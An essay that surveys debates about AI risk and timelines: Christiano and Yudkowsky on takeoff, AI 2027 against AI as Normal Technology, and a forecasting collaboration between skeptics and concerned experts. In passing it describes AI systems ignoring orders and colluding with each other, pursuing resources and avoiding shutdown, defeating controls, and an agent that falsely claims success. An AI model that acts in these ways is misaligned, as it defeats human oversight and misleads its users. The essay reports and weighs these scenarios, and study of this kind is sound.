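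Christiano also said that his fear of AI was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". He worried because powerful competitors with different goals are easy to create and hard to avoid creating, even in a gradual takeoff. Takeoff speed was therefore not a crux for him on whether AI is dangerous, but it mattered more for deciding what to do, since a fast takeoff makes it more important to prepare in advance.

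### The search for a near-term bet

Christiano wanted to make a bet with Yudkowsky, who repeatedly suggested that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people with views like Christiano's. Christiano thought that anyone who says this should be able to name in advance something on which the two views differ. They spent over an hour of the first debate looking for such a disagreement and didn't find one.

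One candidate for a bet was whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, and said he would take it as a sign that Christiano's prediction was coming true. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world ended. Ordinary growth in the early years is not evidence for either view, since both men expected it.

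They also discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. Christiano guessed that its earnings would reach a level under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two. He offered to bet against Christiano's smooth path. Christiano declined because he too thought Codex might fail to make money, and said he could only bet against big jumps.

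An example with invented numbers shows why this left so little to bet on. Suppose both men give stagnation a 30% chance. Christiano gives smooth growth 60% and a jump 10%, while Yudkowsky gives them 45% and 25%. If growth turns out to be smooth, an observer who started at even odds should move to 4 to 3 in Christiano's favor, or about 57%. A jump would move the observer to 71% for Yudkowsky, but both men think a jump unlikely. The most probable result would therefore hardly change anyone's mind, even though the two disagree completely about the eventual outcome.

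Near the end of this search, Christiano said his main update was that he now understood Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come from nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even if somebody could come from nowhere with one that ended the world. Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness would prevent the first but not the second. Christiano noted that this removed most of the easily measured differences between them, because money had been the obvious way to tell whether an AI was a big deal. He still thought Yudkowsky's models of a sudden threshold were "bonkers".

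The most testable forecast of the evening was Christiano's prediction that Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI because it couldn't sustain its enormous markup. Within three years Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. Coding assistants have also earned far more than his schedule for Codex suggested. Neither miss is much evidence about takeoff, because Yudkowsky had made no counterprediction about Nvidia and the two never agreed on what would count as a jump in Codex's income. They returned to near-term predictions that autumn and eventually agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

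### Shah and Yudkowsky, and how well civilization copes

The last of the conversations took place in November 2021. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) began from Shah's summary of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, which Shah also published in revised form. In the version in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), Yudkowsky's first premise is that people will very likely keep improving AI until they reach AGI, and that the world then ends unless someone uses the AI to prevent it. The case for a pivotal act depends on this step, because if early AGI left people several years to study it and correct their mistakes, as Shah had suggested in 2019, nobody would need such an act.

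According to MIRI's index, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed why an AI's alignment might carry over to new situations less readily than its capabilities. Soares had given one reason in his notes on the Ngo debate, namely that training tends to remove false beliefs and self-defeating plans whatever the AI's goals are, so it makes the AI more competent without determining what goals it pursues. For example, an AI might learn in a laboratory to give answers its testers approve of, and then be put to work running a power grid. It will still understand electricity, because the physics is the same. But in the laboratory, the answers that pleased the testers were mostly the ones that helped them, and that may not be true on the grid.

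Shah had already said in September that he had changed his mind, in a comment on the second log from Ngo and Yudkowsky. He called Yudkowsky's point about regulation fair and said it moved him somewhat toward fast takeoff. He then corrected himself, because a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition might never show up in the output figures if everyone died first. He now expected somewhat less AI in everyday use before dangerous AI appeared, but he wasn't sure that this changed his estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe.

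Regulation falls under society's response, and so does a point raised by a reader when MIRI opened the conversations to discussion on LessWrong. The reader thought a major crux might be whether civilization is generally adequate. This includes whether AI companies will recognize the danger and have some process for handling it, whether government regulation will help or hurt, and how quickly people will take up good ideas about safety.

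A safety researcher at DeepMind answered the questions. He was fairly sure that the leading companies would recognize the danger, and he expected regulation to help, mostly because even badly designed rules would slow companies down. But he didn't think this was the main crux, and said that disagreements about how intelligence works mattered far more. In his model, developers need some unknown level of oversight before an AI will do what they intend. Catastrophe depends on whether the people training powerful systems reach that level, which is mostly a technical matter but also depends partly on how sensibly they and their governments behave. Before changing his mind, he wanted a theory that could explain seatbelt rules and property taxes as well as the response to Covid.

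He is probably right that civilizational competence isn't the whole disagreement. Even with better governments, it would still be unclear whether an AI can do alignment research without becoming a dangerous planner. But the issue the reader noticed runs through all these conversations. Shah's optimism in 2019 depended on developers fixing faults properly, and Ngo's depended on them using the safe period well. Yudkowsky's low opinion of institutions made him doubt that anybody would prepare. It also made him expect little economic change before the end, which is largely why Christiano couldn't find a bet to make with him.

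### Two dialogues of 2023

Karnofsky and Soares returned to the argument about AI-assisted research in an exchange Karnofsky published in March 2023. Soares had read drafts of Karnofsky's essays on AI risk and thought they left out a key difficulty. The two discussed it at length on Slack, and Karnofsky wrote a summary that they revised until both were reasonably happy with it. Soares held that training an AI to do research good enough to make a real difference, including alignment research, would by default make it dangerous. He thought the AI would learn to pursue things useful for almost any goal, such as resources and freedom from interference, without properly absorbing the safety habits its developers wanted. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely than Soares did, at least for some training methods.

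This is very close to the point that Ngo had called a crux eighteen months earlier, and the two men ended the new exchange assigning it different probabilities. The format was an improvement, though, because a reader can learn what they disagree about from a single summary that both accepted, whereas Yudkowsky had repeatedly objected to the wording of Ngo's notes on his views.

In November 2023 LessWrong published a dialogue about AI timelines among Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch). They began by estimating when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the subject.

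One candidate crux was how well AI systems could learn a new task from the material they are given, without further training. Another was how far skills learned in training would transfer to very different work, such as a job that takes months and has no clear score. If they transfer well, companies can train AI on programming and other tasks that are easy to check, and it will largely learn to do the rest as a result. If not, developers will have to overcome many separate obstacles, which was closer to what Erdil expected. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about essentially the same question in 2008. The three also discussed how much to allow for work taking longer than anyone plans.

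This dialogue had an advantage over the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky because its participants disagreed about events they could all live to see. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2027, Cotra's was 2036 and Erdil's was 2063.

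## The 2025 exchange between the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published a far more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, with Scott Alexander (who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Twelve days later Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to change the economy and society over decades, with people still in control. Readers soon treated the two essays as sides of a debate, though neither was a reply to the other.

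Most participants in the earlier dialogues already feared advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" incoherent as usually described, so the two sides in this exchange had much more to discuss.

### What each side expects

In the *AI 2027* story, an AI company automates its programming and then the rest of its research, with each AI system helping to build a better one. The company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In the worse of the two endings, the United States and China rely on AI systems to defend them against each other, but the systems ignore their orders and make a deal with each other. In the better ending, mediocre controls give people enough time to muddle through. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later.

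Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. People often find out whether such a system works only by using it where mistakes can do serious harm, so they adopt it slowly.

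They also think that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, which gives institutions many chances to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system can access to keep AI under control without any scientific breakthrough, and they expect this supervision to be a growing part of people's jobs.

### What the two sides agreed on

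In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem when they looked for a bet. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides agreed on, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

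The article makes eleven points, and the first two depend on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expected that when AI takes over one part of a job, people will move to another part, and the parts that are still slow will limit the whole job. Both also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor added that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

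Both sides thought a single AI system might outscore the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on every capability test cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, but they disagreed about what this would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the tests measure the work they are supposed to represent, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and useful work but thinks it is smaller. It treats some benchmarks of AI research as important evidence of how soon AI could automate that research.

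Neither side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system still couldn't be trusted with an everyday task like booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They were thinking of rare but spectacular failures, such as an AI getting lost in the menus, booking nothing and then claiming success. The *AI 2027* team expected developers to fix such flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

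Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would not be discovering new science independently. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, said they only barely agreed with this. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively. Both sides expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, though the *AI 2027* side saw that as only the beginning.

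The other six points concern policy. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for outside researchers who study AI systems. They want governments to hire people who understand the technology, and they think the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good. They also want governments to watch for an "intelligence explosion" in which a company's AI improves very fast without the public knowing.

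The list is substantial, but it doesn't limit how capable companies may make their AI. The two sides also have different reasons for some of the measures. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one useful safeguard among several. The *AI 2027* authors think it is essential for strong AGI, because they expect the other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. They might one day hand important decisions to AI if someone could rigorously show that it was aligned.

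This agreement doesn't settle the main dispute, because almost all of it concerns the period before strong AGI. A few years of useful but unreliable AI would fit both *AI as Normal Technology* and a version of *AI 2027* with a later date. Both sides also agree that strong AGI would change everything, but this follows largely from its definition and doesn't help anyone decide whether it is coming.

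### The cruxes each side names

Earlier in 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply names recursive self-improvement as the key disagreement and notes that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as something of a side issue. They had written that they expected AI to automate more and more of AI research gradually, not in one sudden moment. The reply accepts this but points out that exponential growth is also gradual, and that gradual change can still be dangerously steep.

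Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them. They think AI is nowhere near it. Even if a company achieved it, they don't think it would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI and a better design can't remove them. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

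Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development is close to a one-sided crux. Most of the AI Futures Project's case for a sudden transformation depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would become less confident if they learned that it could, but they would still expect hospitals, courts and factories to change slowly. A better candidate for a double crux is whether an extremely capable AI inside a laboratory could gain power in the world before people adopted it.

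The AI Futures Project thinks it could, because only three adopters matter much in its scenario: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products, so little would delay them. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The project admits that robots and factories would be harder. Its argument depends on the most aggressive adopters, not the average one, so caution in hospitals doesn't affect it.

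Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of an external limit is the self-driving car. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving took over two decades, because developers can't let cars crash millions of times to learn. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It concludes that AI was slow because it learns so little from each example, a weakness that better AI might overcome. A reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that beginners make the right movements without anyone explaining them, which suggested to him that evolution had built much of the skill in advance. If he is right, the teenager's example is weaker evidence of how fast an AI could learn.

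The two sides disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a figure that one of its members, a doctor, finds believable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The surveys of doctors asked different questions, so both figures may be right. But the two sides would probably struggle to settle a dispute about adoption in the 2030s when they read today's figures so differently.

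They also disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI safety to ordinary computer security, where email filters and browser protections stop phishing even though nobody can make a computer impossible to misuse. The AI Futures Project agrees that this could work while AI stays near human level. But it thinks a superintelligent adversary would be more like Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which will not give up just because its target has a good password. A country that has to worry about foreign spies also checks the loyalty of its own staff, and for AI, checking loyalty means solving alignment.

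The two sides disagree partly about standards of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They think nobody can usefully estimate its probability, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to work from. The AI Futures Project answers that skilled forecasters' estimates of the risk of nuclear war also differ tenfold, yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not call that risk speculative. It also cites a March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the growth of Covid cases with people who trusted the general rule that the world changes slowly. The second group was wrong about Covid, but one case doesn't show how often the rule fails.

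### Whether there is a middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a middle ground is surprisingly hard to find because the two essays assume different causes. AI 2027 assumes that capability determines what happens to society, while AI as Normal Technology assumes that institutions stand between capability and its effects at every stage. Someone who takes a few conclusions from each may therefore hold contradictory beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

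Narayanan and Kapoor think the same thing makes conversation difficult. The *AI 2027* team kept asking them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and saw their refusal as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such forecasts make sense only if the technology drives events, and that people's choices could still lead to very different futures. Another example is their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project answered that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human forecasters to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that by human ability they had meant people equipped with tools, including AI, so arguments about biology missed the point.

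A middle ground may be easier to find than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They say in their own guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a person can coherently accept one without the other. Someone could therefore expect businesses to adopt AI over decades and still doubt that anyone can control a very capable system. A person could also consistently give each causal account a 50% chance of being right, which would be a good reason to want both resilient institutions and alignment research.

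Ege Erdil, from the 2023 dialogue on timelines, and Matthew Barnett have much closer views. They worked at Epoch before they helped found the company Mechanize, and in 2025 they recorded a conversation about when AGI would arrive. Barnett expected it sooner, but that year they also argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work rather than research. Because they agreed on how AI would transform the economy, they could concentrate on how fast. The *AI 2027* authors differ among themselves in a similar way, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were five years apart in November 2025. Even if Kapoor adopted Kokotajlo's date for automated AI research, the two would still disagree about what happened next.

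### How each camp has judged events since

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that in 2025 the quantities they had forecast moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. On one programming benchmark, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

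The scenario's takeoff began about 21 months after publication and ended after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The 65% depends partly on how they averaged, since a simple mean of the individual predictions gives 75%. By July 2026, with more data, their preferred measure had also risen to about 75%.

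They deserve credit for publishing an unflattering grade, but the grade is little evidence of who is right in the larger dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. After GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that they might not have understood it, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. This is consistent, but it means that only AI's effects on the world can test their thesis, and those effects are slower to appear and harder to measure than capabilities.

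When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's were both 2031. All three medians were later by the time of the joint article. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

Less than three months later they moved much further. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.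 All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

They also estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This is hard to reconcile with the joint article, in which they agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which goes well beyond the policies both sides supported in 2025.

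Outsiders can't fully check the evidence that moved them most. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers shorter timelines justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Christiano, who argued in 2021 for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and is calling for a pause.

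*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most important objection. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but he argues that they are only evidence about whether AI can automate AI research. People with long timelines mostly dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because they think it requires data from outside AI research. METR's report does not address that step. So the *AI 2027* authors' largest update concerns a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor had already said was not their crux.

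Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views less, and mainly in what they pay attention to. Their 2025 essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework as applying "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

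Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organization that will, among other things, measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They chart how seriously people take AI's transformative potential against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, and place themselves high on both. In another quadrant they put people who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, including many AI executives and, to their surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics. They still expect human and organizational change to determine the pace, so their position on the main dispute hasn't changed, though it may look like the middle ground they had called so hard to find. The chart also separates two things that *AI 2027* treats as connected, on the view that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome most of the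 obstacles.

Their own evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from a test of open-ended research, described in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report. Kapoor's team took the research questions of two papers that other scientists had submitted to a leading AI conference. A system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to investigate each question and write its own paper. The scientists who wrote the originals scored the system's papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and reviewed its own work too leniently.

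Two papers are a small sample, and one expert thought tighter constraints on the system would have fixed some of the problems. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. A future system that does well would be a step toward the one development that Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

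## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: who took part and how far forecasts moved

The 2023 project with the concerned and skeptic groups grew out of a much larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar counted 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Participants first made forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams online. To encourage good arguments, the organizers gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful.

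At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were also more pessimistic about other threats, but the difference was most pronounced for AI. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

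The forecasts moved a little. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview from September 2024, Karger says the AI experts' median began at 6% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger gives this little weight because news about AI may have changed people's minds during those months, and because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, which makes the starting and final forecasts hard to compare.

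He also followed the arguments as they happened. Some were excellent, he thought, but others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would base a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion. They would go back and forth without making progress.

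### The critics' explanation

Several readers thought the participants had not heard enough of the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, who suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI extinction risk before. He thought this might include even the "AI experts", if they were people who made robot arms. He also thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wouldn't be enough for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

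Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also blamed himself for not being prepared to explain why he disagreed with people who considered recent progress in AI to be hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people held that view. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw his team write fewer and fewer comments over the months.

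If these critics were right, skeptics who spent enough time on the subject and argued with good advocates should have become more worried. The institute designed the 2023 project partly to test this.

### Who took part and what they did

The organizers drew the skeptics from the tournament. They looked for people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, had explained their forecasts well and were easy to work with. They chose nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

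For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from the staff of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds much AI safety work, and then searched more widely. This addressed the complaint about robot arms. But Open Philanthropy also funded the project, so the funder helped choose the members of the concerned group.

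The work lasted from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The institute asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, up to the ten-hour limit. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

Before they started, the skeptics were to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series "The Most Important Century" and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned group had no comparable preparation in the skeptics' arguments. The project was therefore a better test of Alexander's complaint than of McCluskey's worry about experts who mostly talk to people who agree with them.

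Most of the discussion took place in writing on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for possible cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

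The report gives everyone an alias, with names beginning with A to K for skeptics and P to Z for the concerned. In one forum thread, Kim, a skeptic, doubted that AI would greatly speed up its own development. Kim argued that the world has millions of very smart people, so companies could already expand AI research a thousandfold, but they don't because it costs too much. In Kim's view, an AI researcher that cost as much as a human one would not change that.

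Xander replied that AI would be far cheaper, since he had spent only a dollar or two to have GPT-4 write long programs. He also said that companies can't easily hire more good researchers even when they have the money. Kim answered that Google has plenty of money and still chooses not to hire more, so it must not expect much return. Dean, another skeptic, added that chips and data centers would run short because they take years to build. This exchange is much better than an argument about whether to trust Toby Ord, and it covers much of what *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagreed about two years later.

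Participants and staff came up with roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the staff turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked participants for an answer that took about ten minutes. The staff developed four of the most promising into longer questions that took about an hour each.

### How far the forecasts moved

The skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap in percentage points narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecast. The concerned group's final median was still about 170 times the skeptics'.

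Each group had eleven people, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast. The concerned group's median would have stayed at 25% if one participant had not gone from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median also rose because of one person's revision, from 0.1% to 0.12%, though the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The individual forecasts are more informative. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and nobody in that group raised one.

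| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone right away |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness of the risk, which makes a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People's reactions to the risk were more serious than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | The fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arose was less bleak than expected |
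| 21% | 18% | The original forecast had left out regulation |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and governments and the public were beginning to respond. Three of the six gave this kind of response as a reason for lowering their forecasts, and they account for 38 of the 55 percentage points in the group's total decline. One of the three mentioned thinking "a bit more deeply" about regulation, and the project may have prompted that thinking. The other two cited outside events, including a public statement about AI risk by leading figures in the field.

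The participant who began at 65% credited the forum and the quick forecasts, but hadn't become more hopeful about keeping control of AI. They now put 10% on a takeover that would leave people alive, at least at first, which matches the ten points they took off their forecast. Only the participant who looked again at other human species plainly became less worried because of a fact or an argument about how dangerous AI is, so the skeptics seem to have persuaded the concerned group of very little.

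Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one stayed at 0.5% and one corrected a typing error. The largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%, by a skeptic who had come to worry about a period in which AI systems exert more and more control over people without yet being clearly superior. The skeptic compared this danger to that of war between a rising power and an established one.

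The most worried skeptic started at 3%. A conversation about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off, made this person more concerned, and their forecast rose. They later came to expect that regulation would restrict open-source work and slow the technology, and they finished at 2%.

Another skeptic noticed a flaw in their own reasoning. They had said there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. A consistent forecaster can't expect their forecast to rise on average, because today's forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that their forecast will be 1% in seven years should forecast at least 0.5% now.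 This skeptic raised their forecast from one in a hundred million to one in a million, a hundredfold increase that was too small in absolute terms to noticeably change the group's average.

Leaving out the typing error, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, and 11 of those moved toward the other group. That is a larger share than in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, where about a third of scholars described some updating. But a numerical forecast shows changes that people might not mention if asked whether they had changed their minds.

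The medians also make the two groups look more separate than they were. Three of the concerned participants began at 10% or below, and two of the skeptics began above 1%. At the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2%, while forecasts in the concerned group ranged from 2.4% to 55%, a more than twentyfold difference.

### Whether the groups understood each other

The skeptics' steady forecasts would be little evidence about the strength of the case for AI risk if the skeptics hadn't understood it. So at the end of the project, the organizers asked everyone to name the three best arguments each side had made. They then compared the arguments each group listed for its own side with the ones its opponents listed for that side.

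One match concerns the difficulty of extinction. James, a skeptic, wrote that "Extinction or near-extinction is really hard". Zoe, from the concerned group, attributed the same argument to the skeptics and added that an AI would probably have to want everyone dead. Another match concerns incentives. Riley, who was concerned, wrote that economic, political and academic pressures push companies to make AI more capable whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Ash, a skeptic summarizing the concerned side, also mentioned incentives that would lead developers away from caution. Blake, another skeptic, took on the concerned side's role so fully that he complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

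Neither group fully reproduced the other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues sort the skeptics' own arguments under six headings, and the concerned group's version of them under four. The concerned group's version has no heading for the arguments that nobody has good evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people and that 2100 is too soon, though some concerned participants did credit the skeptics with a related point, the delay while businesses adopt AI. In their version of the concerned group's arguments, the skeptics left out the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. They put much more emphasis than the concerned group did on the argument that a terrible outcome deserves precautions even if it is unlikely.

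The test is strong evidence that the skeptics had properly heard the case for AI risk, but not that they understood it as its defenders do. A person can write that alignment is hard without being able to explain why, or why each proposed solution might fail. The organizers also compared whole groups, so an argument counts as understood if a few members mentioned it, and they judged the matches themselves. A stricter test would have neutral readers guess which side had written each summary. Because the survey came at the end, there is no way to tell how much anyone's understanding had improved.

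Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not. Some participants on each side said their opponents had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong, but the organizers never directly asked whether participants felt understood.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the critics in one part of their report and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he sees no evidence that the groups would have agreed after a thousand hours instead of 50 or 100. That is true, but nobody has tried it. The closest attempt is the 2023 dialogue among Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who still disagreed by decades after each had done hundreds of hours of work.

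### Limits of the design

The way the organizers chose the skeptics made persuasion less likely. They had already spent up to four months in a tournament where others argued that AI was dangerous, and they qualified for the new project because they had put the probability of extinction below 1%. A superforecaster whom the arguments of 2022 had moved to 5% would not have been eligible. The project also included no one who was undecided. Its results show that committed people on both sides changed their views little, but someone new to the subject might respond quite differently.

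There was also no control group. The institute could have asked another eleven concerned people for forecasts on April 1 and May 31, with the same eight weeks of AI news in between but no assigned reading or discussion. If their median had also dropped by five points, that would suggest the discussions didn't cause the change, whereas a median that stayed at 25% would suggest they had more effect than the participants reported. Without that comparison, the only evidence about causes is the participants' own accounts.

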